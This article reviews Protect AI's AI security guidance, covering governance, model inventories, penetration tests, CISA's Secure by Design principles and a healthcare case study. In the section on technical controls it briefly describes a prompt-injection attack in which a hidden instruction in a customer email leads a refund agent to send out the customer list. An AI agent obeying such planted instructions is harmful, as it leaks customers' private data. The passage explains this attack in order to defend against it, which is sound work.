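Dan McInerney, Protect AI's lead AI threat researcher, described how companies lose control of the second risk. Machine learning engineers install small open-source tools to work faster, and soon nobody knows what is running on the network. He suggested giving the engineers a week to install whatever they need, then testing all of it and deciding what they can keep. For the test, the company gives a penetration tester (someone it pays to attack its systems) an ordinary engineer's laptop and sees how far they can get. McInerney said such tests had several times found web servers that nobody had checked for security, and that an attacker could use one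 to reach the accounting department.

McCarthy's plan combines governance with technical security, because the test finds the problems and someone with authority then decides what to remove. But it leaves the network exposed during the first week, so the engineers should do the installation on an isolated part of it.

McCarthy also asked how organizations could close the knowledge gap between security teams and engineers. Marcello Salvati, another huntr researcher, told engineers to ask their security colleagues about their concerns and to take a course in secure coding. In a different episode of The MLSecOps Podcast, Kaleb Walton said the gap affects where a company puts its security checks. Data scientists often work in notebooks, documents in which they write and run code piece by piece, so he said the checks have to reach them there.

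### The interview with Chris McClean

McCarthy returned to governance in a February 2025 interview with Chris McClean of Avanade. The MLSecOps Podcast's description of the interview does not distinguish McCarthy's views on combining ethics, risk management and security from McClean's.

McClean explained his own position more clearly on another podcast, Pondering AI's *Digital Ethics and Regulation w/ Chris McClean*, where he put governance structure first among the areas that need attention. He reasoned that a company with good general controls is already ahead when a new kind of AI arrives, and can adjust the controls once it sees how people use it. McClean had spent more than twelve years at the research firm Forrester, where he led its work on governance, risk, compliance and ethics, according to AI Infra Summit's *Chris McClean*.

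The huntr guests started instead with what is installed on the network. A governance committee can't oversee a model it doesn't know about, but a security team that finds an unsafe tool may have no power to remove it. A company can start on governance and an inventory of its models and tools at the same time, and the inventory is usually quicker to begin.

Ethics also covers harm outside the scope of security testing. A tool that evaluates call center workers could resist every attack and still rate some workers unfairly.

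### CISA's three principles applied to AI

Protect AI credits all five articles, published between 26 March and 22 April 2025, to both McCarthy and Kelley, so the ideas are as much Kelley's as McCarthy's. In November and December 2025, Palo Alto Networks published articles with the same or similar titles under the names of Hitendar Sethi and Kay Clark. This later series, which has four parts and omits the healthcare case study that ended the original, is not evidence of McCarthy's views.

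In Protect AI's *The Evolution of AI Security* (2025), Kelley and McCarthy apply the three principles of CISA's Secure by Design framework to AI. CISA wrote the framework for ordinary software.

The first principle is to take ownership of customers' security. Kelley and McCarthy want companies to set security requirements at the start of design and not leave the job to the security team alone. They apply this duty to organizations that deploy AI as well as those that develop it. A deployer can control who uses a product and what data it receives, but usually can't inspect or repair the underlying model, so it can take responsibility for only part of the product's security.

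Under the second principle, radical transparency and accountability, a company records where its models and training data came from, how it designed the system and which security controls the system uses. Kelley and McCarthy recommend a bill of materials that covers datasets, ready-made models and software frameworks as well as code. Sandy Dunn, a guest on The MLSecOps Podcast, compared this kind of list to a nutrition label that lets an organization's leaders see what a system contains. Kelley and McCarthy also ask for measures of how well the security works, regular assessments, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

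The third principle is to lead from the top. Kelley and McCarthy want boards to receive reports on the security of AI products and its effect on customers, in addition to the security chief's usual updates. They also want AI security staff to have real authority over product investment and development priorities. This principle is the most demanding of the three because it gives those staff a say in whether to delay a profitable product. It goes further than Rosenthal's advice that directors learn about AI risks, since a well-informed board can still ignore its security team.

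### Frameworks and technical controls

In its edition of the white paper, Palo Alto Networks emphasizes two technical catalogs most because they deal with specific attacks and defenses. One is a list of the ten most serious vulnerabilities in language model applications, from the security organization OWASP. The other is MITRE ATLAS, which describes the methods attackers use against AI. The company uses the AI RMF to organize the work and mentions ISO 42001 more briefly, as a way to fit AI security into wider governance.

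The company also matches the AI RMF's functions to stages of development. For example, it matches map to the first planning stage and govern mainly to deployment and monitoring. The second match is poor because govern applies at every stage. An organization that followed it literally might launch a system before deciding who is responsible for it.

Frameworks set out the risks a company should consider, but only technical controls can stop an attack while it is happening. Kelley and McCarthy recommend defense in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't expose the whole system. The approach matters most for agents, AI systems that take actions with limited supervision. Protect AI's *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) describes an attacker who uses prompt injection, instructions hidden in the text an AI system reads, to make an agent send out confidential data through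 requests that look legitimate.

The retailer might have an agent that reads customers' emails and issues refunds, and one email might contain a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. A filter might catch the instruction. If it doesn't, the attack could still fail because the agent has no permission to open the list, or because the system holds every large export until a person approves it. The retailer's policy probably already forbids sharing customer data, but it has no effect on the agent until an engineer turns it into a permission or an approval step.

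The same controls can also limit mistakes that don't involve an attack. In another of Kelley and McCarthy's examples, a bank's AI labels a customer's regular international payments as suspicious. Other AI systems act on the label without checking it, and the bank freezes the customer's accounts and blocks a $10 million transaction. A check between the systems, or human approval before the freeze, could have prevented the harm.

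### The healthcare case study

The last article, Protect AI's *Secure by Design for AI* (2025), describes a healthcare diagnostics company with more than 2,000 patient centers. Its clinicians used generative AI every day, and it had to meet rules from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and regulators abroad. The company had three problems: protecting data that passed between clinicians and scientists, staying compliant whenever a model changed, and adapting its red teaming to AI without a clear standard.

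The company began with an inventory of every AI model it was using or developing. It then added automated red teaming, live monitoring of its models' inputs and outputs, and procedures for responding when something went wrong. Senior managers supported and funded the work.

A model update shows how these parts fit together. Suppose the company replaces the model behind a tool that passes clinicians' questions to scientists. The inventory shows which tools use the old model and who is responsible for them. Testers attack the new version before release, for example by trying to make it reveal another patient's results. After release, monitoring software raises an alert if an answer appears to contain data it shouldn't. Staff then restore the old version, tell the compliance team and add the failed case to the next round of tests. The company can then show a regulator the test report, log and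 incident record, all produced by work it needed to do for security anyway.

The log also creates a risk that Kelley and McCarthy don't discuss. A full record of clinicians' questions may contain a lot of patient data, so the company has to decide who can read it and when to delete it.

According to the authors, the company demonstrated compliance with FDA requirements, reduced its risk, innovated faster and won more trust from clinicians and patients. They don't name the company, give figures for any of these results or explain how it demonstrated compliance. The case study is a useful description of how the controls work together, but it is weak evidence that they were effective.

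### What compliance evidence can show

A company can have excellent records and still have an insecure system. Suppose it has scanned, tested and approved all ten models in its inventory. An engineer then sets up a web server to share some results, and an attacker gets in through it. The company's records are accurate, but the server isn't in them. McInerney's kind of penetration test is more likely to find the server, because the tester searches the network itself instead of relying on the inventory.

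Vulnerability counts can also be misleading. William Woodruff told McInerney on The MLSecOps Podcast about a friend who received a vulnerability report for a function in his software library. The friend searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found no one who had ever used it. In the huntr episode, McInerney estimated that 99% of the findings from one popular code scanner were only warnings. A company that reports fixing 300 vulnerabilities may therefore have fixed very little that an attacker could use.

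Kelley and McCarthy have a good reply, because they ask for testing as well as paperwork. Records are also useful for security. Staff can use them to trace a failure to its data, as Khawaja said, and testers can use them to decide what to attack. An outside auditor can use them to check whether the company did what it promised.

That justifies keeping records, but a company's statement that it "complies" is still weak evidence that its system is secure. Customers and regulators should ask which version the company tested, because a report on last year's model is poor evidence about this year's. They should also ask which attacks the testers tried, which ones succeeded and whether anyone tested again after the repair.

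### Does Protect AI's business color the advice?

One lesson Kelley and McCarthy draw from the case study is that traditional security tools are insufficient for AI and that purpose-built ones are necessary. The case study can't establish this, because it includes no comparison with a company that adapted its ordinary tools. Protect AI sold purpose-built tools, including Recon for automated red teaming, one of the main controls in the case study. It also promoted the white paper by promising to explain which specialized AI security technologies are "essential".

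Some of the best evidence against the lesson came from McCarthy's colleagues. Salvati said in the huntr episode that about 99% of what was on huntr was traditional web applications and network services, and that ordinary hacking skills were enough to test them. McInerney thought an ordinary penetration test of the engineers' part of the network would improve security far more than a test of the model. These claims are more believable because they were awkward for employees of an AI security company to make.

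Still, Salvati's figure was a rough estimate, and huntr was bound to receive mostly reports of ordinary flaws because it offered no rewards at the time for attacks on models themselves. The conversation also took place in March 2024, when McInerney said that a company would not get its network hacked through its language model, and Salvati added "unless you really messed up somewhere". A year later, Kelley and McCarthy explained that an agent with access to email and internal systems makes that kind of attack much easier.

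Government agencies with no tools to sell support part of the case for security tools made specifically for AI. In *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that AI has new kinds of vulnerability that developers need to consider alongside standard threats. According to Help Net Security's *Building secure AI with MLSecOps*, CISA and partner agencies advised organizations in April 2024 not to run a new model immediately in their business systems, and to check it for malicious code with scanners made for AI.

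That is a good reason to scan models, which a company can do with Protect AI's free ModelScan, but it doesn't show that every company needs the full set of products. Kelley and McCarthy made a more modest claim in their article on agents, writing that securing agents means adapting and combining proven practices. Protect AI's commercial interest probably led the authors to overstate how much a company has to buy, but the risks they describe are real.

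A company with a small budget should start with an inventory, prompt software updates and an ordinary penetration test, and scan any model it downloads. Specialized monitoring becomes easier to justify once a system handles sensitive data or can act on its own. Before paying for it, the company should ask the vendor to demonstrate an attack on the company's own system that its existing tools miss.
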